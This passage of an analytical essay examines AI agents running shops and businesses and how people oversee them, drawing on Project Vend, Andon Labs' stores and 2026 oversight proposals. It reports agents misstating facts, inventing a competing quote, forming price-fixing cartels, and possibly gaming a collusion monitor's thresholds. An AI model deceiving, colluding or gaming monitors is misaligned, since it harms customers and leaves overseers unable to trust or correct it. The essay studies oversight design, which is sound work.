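In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about how far such delegation should go. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Without naming Anthropic, their competitor, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei told critics it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Axios stood by its report.

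Amodei distinguished between AI that governs society, which he thought should stay subject to democratic processes, and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is reasonable, but public tenders involve both. Checking whether a bid for scanners includes the right certificates is a task, while deciding how much experience is worth compared with price, for every contract a country signs, is part of governing. A government could hand that decision to an AI while believing it had delegated only the checking.

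## An AI manager set over an AI shopkeeper

No published record shows Diella deciding a contract, but Anthropic has described in detail a much smaller institution that AI did run. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests the safety of AI systems, put versions of Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. When the first version lost money, they gave it an AI chief executive.

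### The first trial

The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. For about a month Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, keep notes, and email people at Andon Labs, who restocked the fridge. They also acted as the wholesaler, though Claudius did not know this.

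Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the shop lost money. The steepest loss came when Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without looking up the cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also gave Anthropic employees 25 per cent off, although they made up 99 per cent of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

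Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to give customers what they asked for. It also thought that better tools and instructions would fix many of the mistakes.

### A chief executive and a checklist

That December, Anthropic published the results of a second trial, again titled *Project Vend* (2025). Claudius now ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, browse suppliers' websites, keep customer records and collect payment before ordering. A second agent, Clothius, designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The chief executive, Seymour Cash, ran on the same model as Claudius. It set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

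The shop did much better. It rarely had a loss-making week, and it opened branches in New York and London. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Seymour refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers, but approved about eight times as many.

Refunds also tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost more than discounts. A 20 per cent discount on a $10 item loses $2 of revenue and a refund loses all $10, so one extra refund cancels the savings from avoiding five such discounts. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite its chief executive. Seymour's supervision was erratic. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. On some nights it and Claudius exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until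 morning.

Anthropic says that making Claudius follow procedures was one of the changes that helped most. Before answering a request for a new product, Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. Anthropic also credits better prompts and the clear division of work between Claudius and Clothius, and says customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

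These are the experimenters' judgements. They changed the models, the tools and the roles over the same months, so it's impossible to tell from the trial how much each change contributed, and the newer models might explain a good deal of the improvement. Their explanation of Seymour's failure is more convincing. Seymour shared many of Claudius's blind spots, which they attribute to both using the same model. A stock record of what a cube cost isn't subject to those blind spots, and a customer can't change the recorded figure through persuasion.

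One employee asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour both approved, and Seymour called the idea "brilliant". Another employee then told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law that bans this kind of contract, and Seymour cancelled the deal.

### Which functions people still filled

Beer's five functions show how much of the second shop still depended on people.

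| Function | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| System 1: operations | Claudius sold food and drinks, Clothius designed merchandise | Delivered goods and stacked shelves |
| System 2: coordination | Exchanged reports on Slack | Divided the work between the agents and built their shared tools |
| System 3: control of the present | Seymour set targets and ruled on discounts | Approved purchases and stopped bad deals |
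| System 4: planning | Claudius looked for suppliers and products | Chose new models, tools and cities |
| System 5: purpose | None | Set profit as the goal and appointed the chief executive |

Seymour's role loosely resembles that of CORFO's sector committees over a Chilean factory. A committee was meant to hear only about problems that a factory had not fixed in time, while Seymour was supposed to approve every financial decision. A textile committee might also know things that a mill's manager did not, whereas Seymour knew roughly what Claudius knew.

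People also had to settle who was in charge. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted for "Big Dawg", which a colleague called Mihir had suggested. Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected the real chief executive, and the project's overseers had to take back control. In an ordinary firm, an employee who made the same claim would have had to get it past the board, the bank and lawyers.

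### Shops with human staff

Since those two trials, Andon Labs has given newer models larger businesses to run. In 2026 it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to make a profit. Luna was running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August. It designed the brand, chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired staff after telephone interviews, taking over planning that people had done for the office shop. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes the human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves.

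By September, Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, according to an SFGATE article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In May, Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that a Stockholm café run by Mona, an agent using Google's Gemini, had taken in a little over $5,700 in its first few weeks and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. A shop with rent and wages to pay is much harder to run than a fridge, so these figures don't show that newer models are worse at business than the ones in the office. Andon Labs also says it never expected Luna to make a profit.

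The staff often corrected their AI managers. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove and suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, but the baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas displayed Mona's stranger purchases. In San Francisco, Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking a clerk to remove it. The clerk, who called Luna a decent manager, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he sometimes ignored Luna's requests to check something in the back because he didn't want to leave the shop floor unattended.

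Luna needed help to deal with an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and reconsider the employee. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is also the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay, so "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", as the company put it (Fortune, 2026).

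Accounts differ on how much Luna decides. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's voice, lists orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules that no human approved first, and says "If this store fails, it's my failure". SFGATE's reporter wrote that people had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. Luna's account is unreliable, since the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) lists the shop as an AI incident partly because of Luna's false statements. Luna has no savings or career to lose if the store fails, and Andon Labs, which signed the lease, would have to pay the rent.

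Models newer than Luna's have shown a different weakness in simulated shops. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 told a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. In separate business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its competitors and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 won that contest with an average balance of $11,182.

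Anthropic appointed Seymour largely to stop Claudius from giving too much away. But a shopkeeper that engages in price-fixing needs a manager who will turn down profitable deals. Another copy of the same model, with its own sales target, seems poorly suited to that job.

### Three overseers, or one overseer three times

Adding more managers sounds like an obvious remedy. Suppose a shopkeeper proposes 1,000 bad deals and an overseer fails to notice 10 per cent of them, so that 100 go through. If a second overseer misses 10 per cent of those, 10 go through, and a third overseer leaves only one. Together the three miss:

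0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

The multiplication works only if a deal that fools the first overseer is no more likely than any other bad deal to fool the second. The onion contract was not like that. Suppose that a share s of bad deals fools every copy of a model, because they all lack the same piece of knowledge, and that the copies miss each of the others independently with probability q. Then n overseers together miss:

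s + (1 − s)qⁿ

In the table below, q varies so that a single overseer always misses 10 per cent.

| Bad deals that fool every copy (s) | Missed by one overseer | Missed by three | Missed by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.1% | Almost none |
| 1% | 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 9% | 10% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Even if only 1 per cent of bad deals fool every copy, three overseers let through about eleven times as many as the simple multiplication gives. Adding seven more hardly helps, because the share of bad deals that get through can never fall below s. Every overseer in the table misses 10 per cent, so testing each one separately would not reveal the problem. A tester has to compare which deals each one missed.

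Extra overseers can also block good deals. If any one of three overseers can veto a deal, and each independently rejects 5 per cent of good deals by mistake, the shop loses 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, of its good deals.

Copies of one model tend towards the lower rows of the table because they have the same weights, the numbers set in training that hold a model's knowledge and habits. A different prompt can make one copy stricter, as the fall in discounts suggests, but both copies may still fail to look up a relevant law. Because answers vary by chance, a second copy can catch an occasional slip, but it is much less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes every time. Copies may also work from the same reports, so a customer who deceives the shopkeeper can deceive its manager too. Anthropic had warned after the first trial that agents built on similar models might go wrong for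 similar reasons.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Using another company's model as the overseer should help, but perhaps less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The figure was 97 per cent on one set of questions for two closely related models from Meta, and 99.9 per cent for two models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer. These pairs were not typical, but more accurate models generally agreed more on their errors. A strong model might still be the best overseer because it makes fewer errors, even if it shares a larger proportion of them with the shopkeeper.

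*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error (its average squared size, if the forecasts are unbiased) by (1 + 2r)/3. With r = 0.77 this factor is 0.85, so averaging the three models' forecasts would remove only 15 per cent of the variance, compared with 67 per cent for three independent forecasters.

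The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for people. That range comes from earlier research, and some events surprise everyone, so a fairer comparison would test people and models on the same questions. The gap is probably too large for the difference in questions to explain all of it.

A test from October 2026 suggests that the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. The study attributes this gap to shared errors, though a vote can also do worse than the best model because weaker models outnumber it.

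At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which suggests using them to flag questions for review rather than to vote. If a lawyer who knew the answers reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, at most 1.6 per cent of the final answers would be wrong, compared with 9.5 per cent for the best model alone. The lawyer might have a great many questions to review, since a single dissenting model would be enough to flag one. The method also can't catch an error on which every model agrees. For example, it wouldn't have led anyone to check the onions, because Claudius and Seymour agreed about them.

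## Recursive oversight for organisations run by AI agents

An AI overseer can make the same mistakes as the agents below it, as Seymour Cash did over the onions, so people still have to check some of the work. But there are few people to do this, and they are slow. The usual answer is recursive oversight, in which every level of an organisation oversees the level below in the same way. Each level deals with what it can and passes up the rest, much as the wards do in Beer's hospital. Several 2026 proposals adapt this idea to AI agents, and some borrow directly from Beer and Ashby.

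### How much a person can check

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, divide the problem into four layers and assign an established science to each. Control theory covers the single agent, and the study of complex systems covers groups of agents. Cybernetics covers the people who supervise them, and the engineering of large computer services covers the whole fleet. The third layer applies the law of requisite variety to human supervisors. People can respond to only so many situations, so their tools have to multiply what they can do. With V for variety and G for the gain from tools such as summaries and automatic sorting, the condition is:

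V(people) × G ≥ V(agents)

The requirement has to hold when the agents are at their peak, not just on an average day. Telukunta and colleagues think an organisation that cannot meet it should not deploy the agents.

The variety of a real office is hard to count, so this section uses decisions per hour as a rough proxy. The measure is crude because a thousand identical refunds contain much less variety than a thousand different ones.

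Suppose a lender's agents make 2,000 decisions an hour on an ordinary day and 6,000 an hour at the end of the month. Five reviewers can each check 12 decisions an hour, or 60 between them. The tools therefore need a gain of 33 on an ordinary day and 100 at the peak. A filter that sends 3 per cent of decisions to the reviewers gives them 60 an hour on an ordinary day, which they can just manage, and 180 an hour at the peak. After four hours at the peak, 480 cases are waiting. Ordinary days take up all the reviewers' time, so they never clear the backlog, and the next month's peak adds to it.

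The lender could hire ten more reviewers, slow the agents down, or tighten the filter until it sends them only 1 per cent of decisions. Tightening the filter is cheapest and meets the condition exactly, but it can still let bad decisions through. Suppose that 1 per cent of all decisions are bad, which is 60 an hour at the peak, and that the filter picks out 42 of these along with 18 good ones. The other 18 bad decisions go through unreviewed every hour. The reviewers may well think the system works very well, because most of the cases they see are bad.

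A filter that picked 60 decisions at random would also meet the condition, but on average it would catch fewer than one bad decision an hour. G measures how much work the tools save people. To learn what the tools miss, the reviewers also have to check a random sample of the decisions the filter let through. About 3 in every 1,000 of those are bad, and checking 1,000 would take the whole team nearly 17 hours.

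Telukunta and colleagues also write the condition in terms of information theory, where H is the amount of uncertainty in something, A is the agents' behaviour and O is the overseers' response:

H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A | O)

The last term would normally mean the uncertainty about the agents that remains for someone who knows the overseers' response. On that reading, the condition always holds. An overseer who ignores the agents and tosses a coin leaves the uncertainty about them unchanged, so the right-hand side is zero and the overseer still meets the condition. For the condition to test anything, the organisation would have to replace the last term with the amount of uncontrolled behaviour it will accept. The version with the gain can fail, although Telukunta and colleagues admit that some of the quantities behind it are hard to estimate.

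Both sides of the condition also change over time. People lose skills that they don't use. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) points out that a credit analyst who has not exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review an agent's decisions. It recommends requiring reviewers to practise on realistic cases and renew their qualifications. The number of agents also tends to grow, and the number of pairs that might affect each other grows faster, from 45 with ten agents to 4,950 with a hundred. Telukunta and colleagues call the result a paradox, because the better a company becomes at releasing new agents automatically, the sooner it has more agents than its supervisors can oversee. They advise funding automated release and supervision from the same budget.

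Another proposal would make the agents' freedom depend on their record. A lender that wants 99 per cent of decisions to be good allows itself 160 bad ones in every 16,000. As the agents use up this allowance, more of their work goes to people. But only detected errors count against the allowance, so a filter that hides bad decisions would also give the agents more freedom.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, a category that includes credit scoring. They must be able to interpret the system's output, override it and intervene. The article sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. Telukunta and colleagues suggest that auditors fill this gap by asking for the organisation's estimate of its peak and an account of the staff and tools that match it. This would be useful, provided the auditors also asked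 about the 18 bad decisions an hour.

Telukunta and colleagues write that authorities can enforce the article for high-risk systems from August 2026. That date follows the Act's original timetable, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these rules, so the duty may begin later.

### Three studies of the public record

To test the framework, Telukunta and colleagues carried out three studies using public sources. In the first, they screened 363 items, mostly from incident databases and company disclosures, and kept 62 failures of AI agents. An AI model extracted the facts of each case, and fixed rules then assigned the failure to the earliest layer that could have stopped it. That layer was the single agent in 52 cases. But 51 of the 62 failures (82 per cent) also involved at least one other layer, which is their main evidence that controls on individual agents are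 not enough.

The 82 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks, because it counts layers other than the main one, and models from two companies overlapped by only 17 per cent on average when listing those layers. If one model listed layers 2 and 4 and the other listed 3 and 4, for example, the overlap would be one layer out of three, or 33 per cent. Agreement was higher on which cases to include and on the main layer. Two passes by the same model, with differently worded instructions, had a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Between the two companies' models, kappa was 0.64. The framework's first author settled the disagreements.

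The second study examined the documentation of 22 tools for running agents. None fully covered the dangers of agents affecting one another, and three covered them in part. This is probably the most reliable of the three results, since a company that sells a feature to address these dangers has good reason to mention it.

The third study scored 35 organisations' use of agents from case studies, engineering blogs and job advertisements. All 35 fell in the lowest of five maturity levels, and the scoring rule explains much of this result. Each layer receives a score from 0 to 1, and the total is 0.6 times the lowest score plus 0.4 times the average. None of the 35 had published evidence of any control on interactions between agents, so they all scored zero on that layer. To leave the bottom level, they would have needed an average of 0.83 on the other three. Telukunta and colleagues also counted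 anything undisclosed as absent, though a bank, for example, might have good reasons not to publish its defences.

They report that two of their predictions failed. For instance, they expected human supervision to be the weakest layer, but it wasn't. They also concede that the second and third studies may have found the same thing. Few companies run large groups of agents yet, so there may be little demand for tools to manage such groups.

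### An alarm that skips the managers

A reviewer who notices a pattern still has to get somebody to act on it. Telukunta and colleagues revive Beer's algedonic signal for this purpose. Alerts above a set severity skip every tier of management and go straight to the responsible executive.

In their invented example, one agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and records its conclusion in a store of information that other agents read. Those agents lock accounts and cut off computers across the company, and staff receive thousands of tickets, each plausible. Nobody could find the mistake by reading one ticket, but an alarm on the total number of lockouts would go off at once.

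Like Beer's original, this alarm misses any harm that nobody measures. Letting staff, customers and perhaps the agents themselves raise it too would remedy this, but would soon produce too many alarms. If each of 500 agents raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours of work, the executive receives one every two hours, day and night, and will presumably stop reading them. A duty team could check the alarms first, but if it worked for the managers whom the alarm is supposed to bypass, the alarm would hardly bypass them. The team would have to report to someone else, such as the board's audit committee, and have no power to delete an alarm.

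Telukunta and colleagues want time limits for passing cases between tiers, but they set none for the executive's answer. A sensible limit depends on how quickly the harm builds up. At 18 bad decisions an hour, a one-day wait allows 432 bad decisions and a one-week wait allows more than 3,000. Cybersyn's designers faced the same choice when they set each factory's recovery time, but harm built up more slowly there. A cotton mill sent in its figures once a day, and a broken loom could spoil only a limited amount of yarn by the next morning.

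There also has to be a default response when nobody answers an alarm. The agents could automatically lose only the power that the alarm concerns, such as the power to lock accounts, and carry on with everything else. Shutting everything down would be safer against some faults, but then anyone who can raise an alarm, including a competitor posing as a customer, could halt the company.

None of this helps if the executive reads the alarm and ignores it, as senior officials did with the warnings about Robodebt. A copy therefore has to reach somebody the executive cannot dismiss, along with a record of when the alarm arrived and what the executive did about it.

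### Passing every local check

In the lockout example, most of the agents did their own jobs reasonably, given what they had read. In September 2026, De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at the Spanish bank Santander's AI laboratory simulated a related failure in lending.

They gave 200 simulated credit agents applicants from two groups with the same true creditworthiness. One group had thin files, meaning short credit histories, which made any estimate of their creditworthiness less certain. Each agent subtracted a penalty for uncertainty:

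score = estimate − λ × uncertainty

The uncertainty was 0.30 for ordinary applicants and 0.65 for those with thin files, and λ was the agent's degree of caution. Suppose two applicants both have an estimate of 0.70 and λ is 0.4. The ordinary applicant scores 0.58 and the thin-file applicant 0.44, so an agent that approves scores above 0.5 accepts the first and rejects the second. The local check tested only whether applicants with the same score received the same decision, and every agent passed it every time.

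All the agents adjusted their caution in response to a shared signal about loan losses. Averaged over 20 runs, the gap between the two groups' approval rates rose from 5 to 41 percentage points over 400 rounds, and no check failed. In a second version, a monitor tracked the gap across all the agents together. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the program reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction that grew with the excess. This held the gap at 5.2 points.

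The simulation's agents were simple formulas, and it used no language model. The monitor could read the gap directly, and the simulation left out what the corrections would cost the lender. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration of a mechanism and say that the size of the effect will not carry over to real banks.

A more basic objection is that this failure is hardly collective. Any one of these agents working alone would also turn down too many people with thin files, and a local check that compared the two groups' approval rates would have caught the problem. The simulation therefore shows the danger of choosing a poor local check, which is useful to know, but a poor check is easier to fix than a collective failure.

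A chain of agents gives a clearer case. Suppose that a loan application has to get past five of them, one for identity, one for income and so on. Each passes 95 per cent of one group and 90 per cent of the other, and the bank's rule allows each agent a gap of 5 points. If their decisions are independent, the shares that get through all five are:

0.95⁵ = 77 per cent, and 0.90⁵ = 59 per cent

The overall gap is 18 points, even though every agent is within the rule. To keep it to 5 points, the bank would have to limit each agent to a gap of about 1.3 points, which it could work out only if somebody knew the chain had five agents. The proposal's basic controls therefore include a register of all the agents and a map of which ones depend on one another.

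Monitoring a whole population of agents also requires a definition of normal. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues suggest comparing the mix of decisions that the agents make with an expected mix, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). In a second simulation, this gave a median of 65 steps' warning before the agents broke a rule, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only forbidden actions. However, they had built the simulation so that harmless decisions shifted first, which favours their monitor. It would miss any harm that left the mix unchanged, such as lending to the same number of people but the wrong ones. The bank also sets the expected mix, so if it expects to approve very few people with little credit history, the score will stay close to 1 while the agents do that.

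### Warnings, fines and suspensions

Agents that profit from breaking a rule may keep breaking it after someone notices. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, want to make violations unprofitable with a governance graph, a public chart of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it between them. In one version, an agent starts as active, and successive violations move it to warned, then fined, then suspended. Good behaviour or the passage of time can return it to active. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records such as prices and logs, and a second program, the Controller, applies the penalty that the chart prescribes. Neither program needs access to the agent's reasoning.

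For an agent that cares only about profit, the penalty works if:

p × S ≥ gain from breaking the rule

where p is the chance that a violation leads to a penalty and S is the size of the penalty. If collusion earns an agent $100 a round and leads to a penalty half the time, the penalty has to be at least $200.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which two AI-run firms sold two products over many rounds. In each round the firms chose how much of each product to make, and making more of a product lowered its price. The firms could not talk to each other, but both could do well if each took one product and left the other to its rival. The Oracle watched for four signals: firms changing their output in step, differences between their output disappearing, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in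 one product. Fines rose from 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200.

| Result (90 runs in each column) | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The runs used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with the others, and the graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The written ban on collusion carried no penalty and made no reliable difference. Two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adjusted the penalties in trial runs and then left them unchanged while collecting these results, so they did not tune the graph to the runs in the table.

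Still, the fines did not deter the firms completely. The Controller issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines a run, and suspended a firm 12 times. Firms that expected the fines and wanted to avoid them would have been fined far less often.

The way the experiment measured collusion is a bigger worry. The researchers graded each run by how far one firm dominated a product and how far each firm specialised, which were also two of the Oracle's four signals. A firm that learned to keep both figures low would have appeared to collude less, even if it competed no harder. Profits fell by 16 per cent, which suggests a real change, but the fines may explain part of the fall. The prices customers paid would be a better test. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a market with two firms and no new entrants is a narrow setting.

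A fine also has to matter to whoever receives it. These firms had instructions to maximise profit, so any fine worked against their goal. A real agent has no money of its own, so its owner would pay. That works if the owner then corrects the agent, but an owner who earns more from collusion than they pay in fines won't correct it. Suspension is harder to ignore, because a suspended agent can't do the work.

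Pierucci and colleagues argue that a graph is also much easier to check than the agents. An inspector would have to examine every pair of agents to be sure that the group will behave well together, but would have to check the graph only once, however many agents join. This is true of the graph's internal logic but less convincing for the signals, because a hundred agents may find ways to collude that two never would, and somebody then has to add a signal for those new ways.

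### Who controls these controllers?

Patrick Rivett asked Beer who controls the controller, and the question applies to all of these designs. Telukunta and colleagues end their chain of alarms with an executive. They also want the organisation to measure its own oversight, for example by recording how quickly managers respond, but the executive could presumably ignore those figures as well as the alarms. The governance graph depends on a person whom Pierucci and colleagues call the "institutional modeller", who decides what counts as a violation and what the penalty is. The graph's log and digital fingerprint would expose a secret change to the rules, but they don't protect against a bad rule that the modeller adopts openly. Rules for changing the rules remain a subject for later research.

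The Santander proposal goes furthest. It makes the board accountable, has internal auditors test the controls, and produces records for outside supervisors to inspect. Banks, unlike most organisations that use agents, already have supervisors with legal powers. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recognise that a bank testing its own design has a reason to find that it works, so they want outside academics involved, with the right to publish whatever they find.

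Adding levels does not answer Rivett's objection. Its main advantage is that a small number of overseers is enough, and none has too much to follow. If one overseer can handle ten units, 1,000 agents need 100 overseers, with 10 above those and 1 at the top, for a total of 111. It is also fast, because someone who knows the work can fix most faults on the spot. Telukunta and colleagues recommend this arrangement, with each team supervising its own agents within limits that the company sets.

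But each level also loses information. If each of the three levels notices 80 per cent of the serious problems that reach it, the person at the top hears of only about half (0.8³ = 0.51). Nobody oversees that person, just as Cybersyn's chain of alarms stopped at the head of CORFO. The other 110 overseers depend on that person for their jobs or, if they are AI agents, for their instructions. In Chile, CORFO's staff and the mill workers could strike, resign or talk to a newspaper. AI overseers might do none of these things unless somebody had designed them to.

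### Subpoenas and expiry dates

An outside check can correct an organisation without its leaders' consent. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) treats some advanced AI systems as a fourth holder of power, alongside people, the state and companies, and borrows remedies from constitutional law. It proposes that independent bodies should be able to subpoena documents and testimony, and that an AI system's authority to make decisions should expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. People would be able to override AI where the stakes are high, communities could refuse a system after an assessment of its likely effects, and AI could be barred from decisions such as criminal sentencing and asylum.

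Subpoena power deals with the problem that Australia's Ombudsman had, of relying on the departments he was investigating for his evidence. An outside body will always have far fewer staff than the agents have decisions, but it doesn't need to keep up with them to find a widespread fault. Suppose that 1 decision in 100 is bad, and that inspectors can recognise a bad one when they see it. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none is:

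0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05, or 5 per cent

A random sample of 300 decisions is almost equally informative whether the agents have made a hundred thousand decisions or ten million. The inspectors have to draw the sample themselves, because an office that chose its own could pick only its good decisions. But sampling is unlikely to catch rare disasters. If 1 decision in 100,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 300 has about a 0.3 per cent chance of including one.

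An expiry date means that an organisation must persuade somebody to let it keep using a system, whereas normally critics must persuade it to stop. But renewals take time. If a country has 1,000 such systems on two-year terms, 500 come up for renewal each year. Spending ten days on each would require 25 examiners working 200 days a year. With five examiners, each system gets two days, and renewal may become a formality. Longer terms for low-risk systems would reduce the work. The examiners also need good evidence. A two-year term for Robodebt would have run out in July 2017, three months after the Ombudsman wrongly cleared the scheme, and the government would very likely have renewed it.

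Outside checks are slow. A team leader can stop an agent in a minute, while an investigation may take months and a court case years. At 18 bad decisions an hour, almost 13,000 would go through during a 30-day inquiry. The outside body could order the agents to stop while it investigates, but the lender's five reviewers can handle only 60 of the 2,000 decisions made each hour, so 97 per cent of applicants would have to wait. Waiting for a loan is a nuisance, but people waiting for a benefit payment may be unable to buy food. A court might therefore hesitate to order a stop, and the organisation's leaders might count on that.

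The power to stop an AI-run organisation is therefore only as good as the other ways of doing its work, such as an older version of the software, another supplier or trained staff. All of these cost money even in years when nothing goes wrong, so managers will be tempted to cut them. Telukunta and colleagues recommend practising overrides and shutdowns every quarter and recording how long each takes. They say that unpractised safeguards decayed on the systems they have run.

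Public pressure can be faster than any official body. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled because of the pandemic. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe how the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools, and how a public outcry made the government go back to teachers' assessments within days. But those students all got their results at the same time and could compare them with what their teachers had predicted. People whom a lender's agents turn down one at a time can't make such a comparison unless the lender has to publish its approval rates.

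Internal and outside oversight suit different faults. A team leader is much better than a regulator at dealing with an agent that misreads payslips. But internal levels, however many there are, are close to useless against a fault that the leaders caused or are profiting from, and in that case a slow outside check is better than none. An organisation whose agents make serious decisions about people needs both kinds of oversight, and somebody other than its leaders should decide which decisions count as serious.

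Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues warn that this can become mere show, with more committees and fewer decisions. They want the central bodies to be small and to have a lot of authority. That also makes them worth capturing, so Rivett could ask who controls them too. The answer differs from the one inside a company because outside checks need not form a hierarchy. A court can overrule the regulator, the legislature can change the law that the court applies, and voters can replace the legislature. Each can be corrected by another as long as they remain independent. The proposals in *The Digital Gorilla* assume a liberal democracy in which they do, an assumption that stopped holding in Chile with the military coup of September 1973.
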